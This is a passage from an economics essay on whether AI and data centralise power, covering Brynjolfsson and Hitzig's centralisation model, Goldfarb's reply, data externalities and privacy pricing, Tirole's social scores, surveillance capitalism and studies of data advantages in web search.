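| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

The threshold is high in the top row because, in the model, headquarters owns all 100 cafés even though it can handle only 20. The managers of the other 80 have almost no reason to make an effort, so the gains from coordinating 20 cafés must outweigh the losses from neglect in the rest. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they again ignore the extra effort that headquarters makes when it owns the cafés.

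Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises *K*. By 2025, models could take in hundreds of pages at once, and in some cases a couple of thousand. They could also look up facts in much larger collections, and engineers had made them faster and cheaper to run. Headquarters staff who once read weekly summaries could therefore examine much more of the business before each decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite Mrs. Fields, Walmart and rising concentration in retail as early signs.

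The thresholds show how the parts of the argument fit together, but they are not forecasts, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business. The comparison also assumes that headquarters owns either all the cafés or none. A headquarters that can handle 20 cafés could own those and leave the other 80 to their managers, and many real chains own some outlets and franchise the rest. In that case, central control could be worthwhile in some cafés long before λ reached 6, and would spread gradually as *K* rose.

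The larger model also assumes that cafés in any group smaller than the whole chain gain from coordination only if headquarters owns them. In the model, fifty independent cafés using the same delivery service would gain nothing from it. This makes central ownership look better than it would if independent businesses could coordinate through contracts or a shared platform.

### Decisions that may stay local

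Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits to their argument. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, such as physical skill or the ability to read a customer's face. Models may also do badly in rare situations because they have few past examples to learn from. For instance, a sales system may have data on many rainy days but none on a burst water main outside the shop. Unusual tastes can cause the same problem.

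They answer that such weaknesses contradict the premise of the book they were writing for, which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They expect people's advantage to shrink to ever rarer cases. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the premise. But for any less capable system, those rare cases, which are often expensive, remain a reason to keep a person with authority on the spot.

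Delay is a problem even for a perfect AI, because more computing power at headquarters doesn't make a late report arrive sooner. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself, and financial traders put their computers close to the exchange to save fractions of a second. Communication links also fail. A café can usually wait a few seconds for instructions, but a headquarters that wants a complete picture has to wait for its slowest source. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) analyses this trade-off, in which a wider snapshot of a network, with every part recorded at the same moment, can improve coordination but arrives later. Suppose that each till has a 95% chance of reporting within a minute, independently of the others. The chance that every till reports within the minute is about 60% with ten tills, but only 13% with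 forty.

Contracts would remain incomplete in an economy run by machines, because AI systems, like people, could not foresee every situation, and they would create new ones for each other. Someone, or some system, close to the event might therefore need the right to decide what to do when the instructions don't cover it. Against this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which a single AI agent did as well as or better than several agents working together. Those studies compare ways of splitting up a task that somebody has already set, so they provide little evidence about whether independent businesses with their own money at stake would find better things to do.

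Law and public preference could also keep decisions dispersed. A competition authority can block a merger that would save money, and privacy rules can prevent a firm from pooling records. Licensing laws require a qualified pilot or doctor. People may want a human judge to pass sentence, even if a machine would do it more consistently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this limit in slides for a September 2025 conference, but call it a matter for politics and law more than economics. That division is reasonable, but a prediction about who will hold power has to include politics and law as well as economics.

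Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local judgement to be especially useful in turbulent periods, so centralisation might not rise steadily. In the abstract of their September 2025 paper, they write that AI "shifts" control towards the centre. They are a little more cautious in the abstract on the publisher's page, where they write that AI "can shift" control and that "choices" as well as conditions may favour decentralisation.

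### What headquarters knows can move outward too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power in organisations but thinks it could also do the opposite. In the paper's model, the managers hold the knowledge that is hard to transfer. Goldfarb points out that in a real franchise, headquarters staff hold much of it, such as how to market a product and run a supply chain. The franchise manual already covers many of the local manager's decisions. If AI codifies what headquarters staff know, a café owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse her customers without paying a franchise fee.

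Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. This shows that AI can replace some of a person's colleagues, but not that the person can compete with a large firm whose teams also have AI. His examples of online platforms support his argument better. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of small sellers tools for payments, deliveries and sales analysis. The platforms handle coordination, but the sellers still choose what to sell. Digital platforms have similarly made it easier for musicians and authors to reach an audience.

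These platforms challenge the assumption that coordination requires central ownership. The model depends more on that assumption than on where the knowledge originated. Some control is still central, however. A seller may own her stock and choose her products but depend on a platform that sets the fees and decides which products shoppers see first.

Goldfarb's argument depends on AI spreading widely, and he thinks it will, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By 2000, more than 90% of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect slower diffusion. But widespread use doesn't necessarily spread control, since a hundred million people with the same chatbot all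 depend on the company that runs it. Goldfarb recognises this, saying that several competing models, and rules that allow open ones, would limit what AI developers could do with their position.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can move outward and that this could make local ownership work where it previously couldn't. But they argue that central ownership will still be more attractive when coordination is valuable enough (high λ) and managers can do little alone (low α). However, α is unlikely to stay low if managers acquire headquarters' skills. With two managers, raising α from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the threshold for central ownership from 1.6 to 3.1.

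Managers' ability matters less in the larger model. With 100 cafés, all within headquarters' capacity, the threshold is 1.2 when α is 0.2 and only about 2.0 when α is 1, its maximum. If the model is right, a large chain that gains a lot from coordination will centralise even if every manager could run her café perfectly well alone. Goldfarb's best reply is therefore that independent cafés could get most of the same gains through a platform. They could share a payment system more easily than they could agree on which café should close. Whether a platform could provide most of the gains probably depends on the industry.

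Both sides use the same examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person billion-dollar companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign of centralisation, and Goldfarb replies that it could equally mean radical decentralisation. One person would make all the decisions in such a firm, but an economy with thousands of them would have thousands of decision-makers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides also list AI start-ups among centralised organisations and quote a co-founder of one, Gamma. The quotation describes a product manager who needed better analytics and built a system himself instead of asking a data team, which seems to fit Goldfarb's argument better.

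Goldfarb doesn't assume that decentralisation would be good. Tools that help a café owner could also help someone plan a cyberattack, spread false stories or develop a weapon, and personalised information might divide people further.

### From a chain of cafés to a country

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect economic centralisation to affect politics. Large firms can spend more on lobbying, and firms that run AI systems can influence what people read. If AI reduces the rewards for learning skills, people may also invest less in education, which could weaken democracy. They add that the political effect will depend more on how accountable the powerful are than on centralisation itself. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson told the New York Times columnist Thomas Edsall that the risk of extreme economic and political concentration was "very real" on the current path, according to HotAir's *Could AI Undermine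 Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026).

Goldfarb doubts that a model of a firm can support broad conclusions about Hayek, socialism and command economies. If it can, he says, then by the same logic the possibility of decentralisation would point to a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". He adds that political economy is not his main field and leaves the question to others.

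One of the model's own assumptions is a good reason for his doubt. It assumes that headquarters and the managers jointly choose the ownership arrangement that produces the most for them to share. Franchise contracts work roughly this way, at least when the managers have other options. But a government that takes over an industry doesn't need the managers' agreement, so it may centralise even where λ is low and everyone ends up poorer.

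## The case that knowing more than others is a source of power

A data holder may gain power simply by knowing more than the people it deals with. This does not depend on whether a central authority can make good decisions, which is what Hayek and his critics argue about. Even a firm with mediocre managers can profit from knowing how much each customer would pay.

### What a seller gains from knowing each buyer

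Suppose a bakery sells an online baking course. Potential customers value it at anything from £0 to £100, evenly spread, and serving an extra customer costs the bakery nothing. If the bakery must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging £50. Half of the potential customers buy, so it earns £25 per potential customer. Buyers value the course at £75 on average, so they gain an average of £25 each, or £12.50 per potential customer. The other half go without, even though serving them would cost the bakery nothing.

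Now suppose the bakery knows each person's valuation and charges exactly that. Everyone buys, the bakery earns £50 per person and the customers gain nothing. The total gain rises from £37.50 to £50. Half of the bakery's extra £25 comes from new sales, and the other half is money that its existing customers used to keep.

Between these extremes, the bakery might know only roughly what each person would pay:

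| What the bakery knows about each person | Bakery earns | Customers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £25.00 | £12.50 | £37.50 |
| Whether the valuation is above or below £50 | £31.25 | £15.63 | £46.88 |
| Which quarter of the range it falls in | £39.06 | £10.16 | £49.22 |
| The exact valuation | £50.00 | £0.00 | £50.00 |

Customers benefit when the bakery knows a little about them. In the second row, the bakery still charges £50 to people who value the course at more than that, but offers it to everyone else for £25. Nobody pays more than before, and some people can now afford the course. In the third row, the quarter of customers who value the course most pay £75, and customers as a whole are worse off than when the bakery knew nothing.

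Personal pricing doesn't always increase the combined gains of buyers and seller either. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a market where buyers choose how much to buy and the seller can only set a price per unit. When the seller uses data to set a different price for each buyer, keen buyers pay more per unit and buy less, while reluctant buyers pay less and buy more. The average quantity stays the same, but some units go to people who want them less. If buyers already know their own tastes, they lose £3 for every £2 the seller gains from the data.

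A firm can also have an advantage over a customer because it keeps records of facts that both once knew. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, give the example of a customer who contests a decision such as a refused loan. The firm can produce transcripts of their earlier conversations, but the customer has to rely on memory. The paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this matters.

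### Why one person's refusal protects so little

Customers cannot fully protect themselves by keeping their data private, because the data that other people share often reveal something about them too. Economists call this effect a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses it with a model of two people and a platform.

Suppose a platform would earn £9 from knowing everything relevant about each of two sisters, and each sister would want £12 in compensation. Each sister's phone records reveal half of this information. If the sisters lead unrelated lives, each would want £6 for her records, but the platform would gain only £4.50 from them, so neither sister sells. This is the best outcome, because the sisters value their privacy more than the platform values the information.

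Now suppose the sisters lead nearly identical lives, so that either set of records reveals half of what there is to know about both. The two sets together reveal two-thirds, because the second largely repeats the first. Once one sister has sold her records, the platform already knows half of what there is to know about the other. Selling the other's records would reveal only another sixth, so she accepts £2. The same is true for her sister, so the platform gets both sets for £4, less than the £6 it would have paid for one. Each sister has given up £8 worth of privacy for £2. Compared with no deal, the sisters lose £12 between them and the platform gains £8.

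This outcome depends on each sister expecting the other to sell, since otherwise both would hold out for £6. But the platform can approach them in turn, a tactic that Bergemann and colleagues call "divide and conquer". It offers the first sister £6, which she should accept whatever the other does, and then offers the second £2. The platform pays £8 in total for information that earns it £12.

The second sister is free to refuse the £2, but she has already lost £6 worth of privacy without anyone asking her. Consent rules don't prevent this, because they let each person decide only about her own data. Lucas notes in *The Surveillance Business* that after the EU and California passed privacy laws in 2016 and 2018, organisations had to change their newsletter sign-ups but the big data companies carried on. The sisters care a great deal about privacy and still sell their data for £2, so a low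 price doesn't show that people don't care. Some economists take it as evidence of that, because people often say they value privacy and then give up their data for very little.

When more people are involved, the data market can be harmful even if they are much less alike. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten. People in the first value their privacy at 90% of what the platform would earn from their information, so they are happy to sell. If people in the second value theirs at five times what the platform would earn, the paper's formula implies that a correlation of only 0.08 between members of different groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good overall.

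Competition between platforms does not reliably solve the problem. Users may split between two platforms so that others reveal less about them, which raises the price of data. But they lose the benefit of sharing one network, and the overall result can be worse than under a monopoly.

Bergemann and colleagues find that individuals' bargaining position weakens as the market grows. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells information about market demand to a producer. As the number of consumers increases, the payment to each falls towards zero and the total paid out stays below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. Once the intermediary has data from many consumers, one more record adds almost nothing to its estimate of demand. This may help rival firms catch up, but it also leaves each individual with little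 to bargain with.

Anonymity doesn't change this. In the same model, the intermediary makes more money by removing consumers' names, because consumers who sell their data no longer face personal prices and so accept less for it. Someone who refuses to sell is no safer, since the producer can still estimate her tastes from everyone else's data.

Data externalities can also benefit people. A driver who shares her location helps others avoid a traffic jam, and patients may learn from each other's experience that they have misjudged a treatment. Bergemann and colleagues show that an intermediary may be unable to make money from such data even when sharing would benefit everyone, so a market can produce too little sharing as well as too much.

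### A score that punishes dissent

In *Digital Dystopia* (2020), the economist Jean Tirole describes how a government could use information to suppress dissent without jailing anyone. It would publish a score for each citizen and give good scores only to people who both treat others well and support the government.

Suppose a market trader deals mostly with strangers, and a good score from the government brings her £10 a day in extra business. Honest dealing costs her £4 a day, and keeping quiet about the government bothers her as much as losing £3 would. If the government scored honesty and loyalty separately, she would deal honestly and speak her mind, because her customers care only about honesty. With a combined score, she has to deal honestly and keep quiet to get the £10. She does both, because she still comes out £3 ahead. Another trader, who minds silence as much as losing £8, would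 end up £2 worse off if he did both. He speaks out, and he also stops dealing honestly because honesty alone no longer earns him the extra business.

The government therefore gets less dissent but more cheating. The score also becomes less informative, since some people with bad scores are dissenters who would otherwise have been honest. Tirole concludes that only a sufficiently autocratic government would choose this. Such a government would become harder to oppose without governing any better.

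The scheme has little effect in a close-knit town, where people judge each other from experience. For it to work, the government also has to keep out rival ratings, because customers would prefer a score that left out politics. And it has to make the rules public, because nobody would pay attention to the scores if officials simply gave bad ones to people they disliked.

A harsher version also lowers the score of anyone who associates with dissenters, so people with good scores drop their dissenting friends. This can backfire if everyone expects everyone else to dissent, because a good score then means having no friends, and the whole population may dissent. In the version published in 2021, Tirole concludes that both methods work best where people have weak ties to each other and are politically docile.

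Private companies can combine information in the same way. Tirole's example is Booking.com, which ranks hotels partly by whether they pay its fees on time, although travellers have no reason to care about that. A dominant news platform could report a politician's achievements only if she treated it leniently on tax or competition law. This would fail if voters heard about her achievements elsewhere. Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not say such schemes are already widespread.

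### From prediction to control

Shoshana Zuboff, in *Caveat Usor*, makes a broader claim: "Unequal knowledge about us produces unequal power over us". She uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business model of Google, Facebook and many other firms. These firms collect more data than they need to improve their services, including details such as whether a person uses exclamation marks. They use the surplus to predict behaviour and sell the predictions to other businesses. Competition drives them to gather more data, and then more kinds of data. Eventually they find that they can predict behaviour most reliably by influencing it.

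Zuboff argues that this logic has spread well beyond advertising. In 2018 the head of Ford, Jim Hackett, talked about collecting data from the 100 million people in Ford vehicles. The company's lending business already knew where its customers worked and whether they were married. Zuboff sees the main political question as who decides who may know what. She therefore welcomes the EU Court of Justice's 2014 ruling for Mario Costeja González, who wanted Google to stop linking his name to an old foreclosure on his home. In her reading, the ruling gave citizens and the law a decision that Google had been making alone.

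Her argument is weakest where it moves from predicting behaviour to controlling it. Some of her evidence is firms' own descriptions of what they can do, and firms that sell advertising have a reason to exaggerate their influence. For example, she cites Facebook's statement that its systems made more than six million predictions a second, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the predictions were or whether they changed anyone's behaviour. A blog post, *surveillance capitalism* (2019), objects that she offers neither a mechanism nor evidence for her claim that surveillance capitalism "erases" free will.

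In *Capitalism's new clothes*, a 2019 review of Zuboff's book, the critic Evgeny Morozov accepts her account of why firms funded by advertising want ever more data. But he points out that she doesn't explain how the rest of the digital economy creates value. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) makes part of Zuboff's argument more precise. It models a platform that recommends products to a user who learns only slowly how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and the platform can learn which ones from other customers. Suppose a blender looks good in photographs but works badly. If buyers find this out within days, the platform has little to gain from promoting it, and the platform's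 knowledge helps customers. If they take a year, the platform can profit by steering people towards bad blenders. A larger range of products makes this worse, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. The result doesn't show how common such manipulation is, but it suggests that researchers should measure how long customers take to discover that a product is worse than it looked.

### When better information helps customers

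Lenders sometimes lose good customers because they know too little about them. Suppose half of all applicants for a £100 loan are certain to repay and the other half have an 80% chance of repaying. A lender that can't tell them apart has to ask for about £111 back to break even. If the safe applicants won't pay more than £108, they drop out, and the lender has to charge the rest £125. With better records, it could lend to the safe applicants for £100 back without making the others worse off. Tirole accepts that data have had such benefits, and cites easier access to funding for small Chinese businesses.

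Information can also help sellers match products to tastes. In an extension of their model, Bergemann and colleagues find that the intermediary lets the producer personalise its recommendations but not its prices.

Insurance is less straightforward. An insurer with a record of someone's driving can reward her for taking care, which gives her a reason to slow down. But suppose one person in a hundred will need a £50,000 treatment. While nobody knows who it will be, an insurer can cover everyone for £500 each. If a genetic test identifies that person and the insurer can see the result, it will charge him £50,000, and the other 99 will have nothing to insure against. Tirole warned in a lecture that compulsory disclosure of DNA tests could undermine medical insurance in this way, according to the University of Auckland's *Are we facing a digital dystopia?* (2020).

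Competition can also protect customers, even from a seller that knows how much each of them values its product. Suppose a rival offers a baking course that everyone values at £30 less than the bakery's, and gives it away because it too costs nothing to provide. The bakery can no longer charge anyone more than £30. Without information about individuals, it earns £21 per person in the market. If it knows every valuation, it earns £25.50, and the extra £4.50 comes entirely from people who would not otherwise have bought the course. Customers gain £24.50 per person either way. In this example, a seller's knowledge of valuations harms customers mainly when they have no alternative. In some markets, customers may have no such alternative or may find it difficult to switch.

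### Bargaining as a group

If the two sisters had hired one agent to sell their records, the agent would have counted the full £16 loss of privacy and refused to sell for less. The platform would earn only £12 from the records, so it would not have paid that much. Bargaining together solves the problem because neither sister can then undercut the other.

Several older proposals rely on this idea. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that firms should treat people's data as work and pay for it, with something like a trade union negotiating the price. The union is essential because Bergemann and colleagues' results imply that people who negotiated alone in a large market would earn almost nothing.

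In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. The lawyer Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people should be able to choose between several such trusts. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a mediator that would take the data of people who agree to sell and remove whatever it reveals about those who refuse before passing it on. But to know what to remove, the mediator would need everyone's records, including those of people who refused, so it would become a very large data holder itself. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to be completely trustworthy.

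Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, apply the idea to AI. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and journalists or researchers may earn little from work that many people find useful. AI makes it easier to extract value from public information. Vincent and colleagues expect most of that value to go to those with the capital to exploit the information, and fear that people will then produce less new information or keep it secret.

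Vincent and colleagues want information producers to form joint ventures that would negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, since competitors who agree on a price may look like a cartel. The researchers therefore ask regulators to create a "safe harbour", a rule specifying which agreements are legal. They also want better methods for estimating how much a given set of data improves a model, so that negotiators know what to ask for. They doubt that open AI models would be enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because people need capital to profit from open ones.

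The proposal is more promising for groups whose information is hard to replace. In a town of 1,000 people as alike as the two sisters, anyone with the records of 100 could learn 99% of what there is to know about everyone. A union could recruit the other 900 and still have almost nothing to withhold. Real people are less alike, but a union of ordinary consumers would still need very high membership to have much influence. Reporters with new facts or laboratories with unpublished results could bargain with fewer members, because their information is harder to get elsewhere.

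Groups that sell data would have to keep AI companies from getting it without paying. That is difficult for anything already online, and a developer can train its model on the outputs of a model that another company trained on licensed data. High fees could also shut out small AI firms and strengthen the large ones. Vincent and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that some groups could share their data freely with everyone except the market leaders. They also admit that a group of sellers could become a harmful cartel. They do not estimate how much any group could expect to earn.

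## How much an advantage in data is worth: evidence from search engines

If one more record adds almost nothing to a large collection, as in Bergemann and colleagues' model, a company with a tenth of the leader's records might know nearly as much as the leader. Search engines are a good place to test this, because Google has about 90% of the world market and improves its results using click-and-query data, the records of what people typed and which results they chose.

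### Why a lead in data might not last

The sceptics' best argument is about sampling error. Suppose a search engine wants to know what proportion of people who type "weather London" prefer one page to another, and the true answer is half. An estimate based on *n* searches will typically be off by

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

which is 5 percentage points for 100 searches and 2.5 points for 400. Four times the data therefore only halves the error. With a million searches for the London weather, the error is down to 0.05 points, and no user could tell if a rival with 100 million had cut it to 0.005.

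Rivals can also copy data or collect their own. Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, offered a browser that recorded what its users searched for on any engine, including Google. In 2011 Google's engineers accused Microsoft of collecting similar data for its search engine, Bing. They had made Google return irrelevant pages for about a hundred nonsense queries, and within weeks Bing was returning a few of the same pages. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share them.

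Records also lose value as they age, because last year's clicks help little with searches about this week's news. The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that results got worse when search engines kept users' data for less time.

Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, compared data to ingredients and said that Google led because it had better recipes. ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs, illustrates his point. The winning program's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2017, although the training photographs hardly changed. Google's own rise is another example. Yahoo led the market in the 1990s with a directory that people compiled by hand, while Google's first algorithm ranked pages by the links between them and ignored what users clicked. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva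 and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google began using click records only in 2001 and led the market by 2003. Varian had an obvious interest in playing down the value of Google's data, but the evidence in these two examples doesn't rely on his account.

### Queries that hardly anyone makes

A query that accounts for one search in ten million will appear about 10 times in 100 million searches and 1,000 times in 10 billion. Suppose two pages could answer it and 60% of people prefer the better one. After ten searches, the better page will have more clicks 63% of the time, the same number 20% of the time and fewer 17% of the time. After 1,000 searches, it is virtually certain to have more. The larger engine has a hundred times as much data, as it did for the London weather, but here users could notice the difference. Google's trap for Bing worked for the same reason. Hardly anyone else had typed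 the nonsense queries, so a few clicks were enough to determine Bing's results.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer, argues in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that rivals need Google's data most for rare queries. Any engine can find the capital of Switzerland, but 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it. Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, cites findings from the American case against Google that people enter nine times more queries on Google than on all its rivals combined, and 19 times more on mobile phones.

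The sampling argument and the argument from rare queries can both hold for the same search engine. Suppose people use a billion different queries, and the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. (Word counts in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.) The table shows how many searches would be for queries expected to appear at least ten times in an engine's data.

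| Searches the engine has recorded | Share of searches that are for familiar queries |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 64% |
| 1 billion | 75% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 100 billion | 96% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of searches adds about 11 points, because the data then covers another set of rarer queries. This logarithmic relation means that returns to data diminish, since the first increase takes 900 million more searches and the next takes 9 billion. A small engine can handle most searches with a modest amount of data, but the leader still has an advantage on the rest.

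### What Google's records would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to study queries that were new to Bing. They found that the click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant results are, rose logarithmically as Bing gathered more data. They predict that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, about 13 more clicks per thousand searches. If adding Google's data would make Bing's ten times as large, each doubling would raise the rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

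The economists call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. Clicks are also a rough guide to quality, since a click-through rate counts a click as a success even if the user leaves the page almost immediately. Desfontaines describes searching for "grand prix attack", a chess opening, and leaving a chess.com page after 1.5 seconds. He then spent 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page before finding a video he liked.

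Most of the study was an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up, but only 1.2% of the Google users in this group moved to Bing. They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing when the two weeks ended and they had to choose again. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

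The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and then left them alone. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

A browser extension reversed the order of the results on each page for some Bing users. They rated the results as worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from zero to a fall of 9 points.

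Allcott and colleagues used these responses to simulate several policies in a market with only Google and Bing, where Bing starts with 11%.

| Policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points | Gain of $6 each a year |
| Make new Chrome users choose a search engine | +1.3 points | Small gain |
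| Make Bing the default on every browser | +39 points | Loss of $73 each a year |
| Make Bing the default at first, then ask people to choose | +15 points | About the same |
| Give Bing Google's click-and-query data | Very little | Very little |

Sharing data has little effect in the simulation because Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and better results would attract few extra users. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five researchers had previously worked at its research arm, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

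### The same algorithm with less data

Frequent queries tend to be easier for search engines than rare ones. Almost everyone who types "facebook", for example, wants the same page. Engines' better results on frequent queries therefore don't prove that having more data helps. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by having Cliqz run one algorithm on the same queries with 12 different amounts of data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them. They drew 5,000 queries from a week of German searches in April 2020. Assessors who didn't know which engine had produced which results rated the top five links for 493 of these queries.

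Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, while those for rare queries were still improving when it used all of its data. The assessors rated Cliqz about as highly as Google on popular queries but much lower on rare ones, where Google's results were only slightly worse than usual. Each rare query came up about once a week, but together they made up 74% of the traffic.

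The 74% figure depends on how much traffic Cliqz could see. A query that only one Cliqz user makes in a week might come up thousands of times on Google. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), an earlier study by Di He and colleagues of several hundred billion searches on two large engines, found that popular queries made up most of the searches. But 74% is a reasonable guide to how often a small newcomer has almost no data to help it.

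The way Cliqz cut its data also affects the result. To simulate having 90% of its records, it multiplied the number of clicks on each page by 0.9 and rounded down, so every page with a single click was left with none. A firm that lost a tenth of its records at random would keep nine in ten of those clicks. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much the last tenth of the data matters for rare queries. Klein and colleagues point out two features that would instead make it understate the value of data. The algorithm kept settings learned from the full records, and cutting every count in proportion left out the random noise in a smaller sample.

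In *The Value of External Data Capabilities in the Search Market*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) studied a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data to suggest queries as people typed. In a randomised experiment, they cut off the leader's data for some users, and the click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%. Unlike Cliqz's algorithm, this one could adapt to having less data, so the result is closer to what a rival would lose in practice. It applies only to suggestions, not to search results.

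The 4.6% fall is similar in proportion to the 5.5% gain that Allcott and colleagues predict for Bing (1.3 points on a base of 23.5%). Neither change looks decisive, but an average can conceal a large improvement on a few difficult queries.

### Knowing more about each person

The sampling argument is about the number of searches, but a firm can also gather more facts about each person who searches. In *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi studied search logs from Yahoo. They found that more data improved the results, and that the engine learned faster when it could track individual users over time. For example, if someone has just searched for chess openings, her click on "grand prix attack" is easier to interpret.

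In *When Should We Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?* (2025), Schaefer considered what happens when a firm adds new variables, such as a person's age or ratings of more films, instead of data on more people. Under some conditions, each new variable improves the prediction by more than the last, because it also makes the existing ones more useful. For example, a grocery bill predicts a customer's income better once the shop knows how many people she feeds. He found increasing returns both in his mathematical model and in a large set of film ratings.

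This can't continue forever, because accuracy has an upper limit. Film ratings may also be a poor guide to search. But the result limits the conclusions we can draw from the square-root rule. A company that runs a search engine, a browser, a map service and a phone system may have an advantage that a rival could not match by recording more searches.

### Why the two studies recommend different remedies

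Allcott and colleagues want regulators to get people to try Bing, while Klein and colleagues want large engines to share their data. One reason for the difference is that Bing already had an enormous number of searches and Cliqz had few. If returns to data are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. A firm with a tenth of the leader's data would then gain one such improvement from getting the rest, and a firm with a ten-thousandth would gain four. Google's data could therefore help a newcomer a lot even if it helped Bing little.

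Klein and colleagues asked people to rate results but didn't test whether better results would make anyone switch. Allcott and colleagues tested how users respond to quality by reversing the order of results, which left the right link somewhere on the page. An engine with no data on a rare query might not show the right link at all. Desfontaines thinks failing on 10% of queries is often enough to make an engine unacceptable to users, though he offers no measurements.

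Klein and colleagues see Bing's experience since 2023 as further evidence for the importance of data. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and greatly improved Bing's algorithm by adding ChatGPT, but Google's global market share stayed at around 90%. The experiment with Bing suggests another explanation, that most Google users never tried the new version.

The two recommendations are compatible. Klein and colleagues describe data sharing as necessary but probably not sufficient for more competition. In the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, sharing alone has almost no effect because few people find out that Bing has improved. A firm like Cliqz also faces the reverse danger, that people who try it may leave when it fails on their unusual queries. In 2020 Britain's competition authority called this a "catch 22" because measures to help users switch would not work well enough until rival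 engines had the data to improve.

### How a market could tip to one firm

A market tips when one firm's lead grows until that firm has nearly all the customers. *Competing with Big Data* (Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, 2021) explains how data could cause this. The paper calls a market "data-driven" if user data make it cheaper for a firm to improve its product.

Suppose a challenger could spend £40 million on a new feature that would bring in £5 million for every month that nobody else had it. The challenger would need eight months to recover its money. But the leader has more data and can build its own version in two months for £5 million. The challenger would then get back only £10 million, so it doesn't build the feature, and investors who can see this won't fund it. The leader has little reason to improve either, because nobody is likely to challenge it. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's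 model, this can happen even if the challenger has better technology. The leader may also be able to enter a second market where the same data are useful and dominate that one too.

Whether a market tips to one search engine depends on how much extra users improve the engine's results and how many new users those better results attract. Suppose an engine gains 10 points of market share, and the extra data improve its results enough to win 1 more. That point brings in another 0.1, and so on, for a total gain of about 11.1 points. If the first 10 points brought in another 10 or more, the engine would keep growing until it had the whole market.

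Estimates by Allcott and colleagues suggest that the effect is weak for Bing. Including this feedback in their simulation made no substantial difference to market shares. Google also pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, which suggests that its data alone isn't enough to keep its users. The feedback could still be strong enough to stop a newcomer with very little data, but the Bing study doesn't test that.

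### The American order

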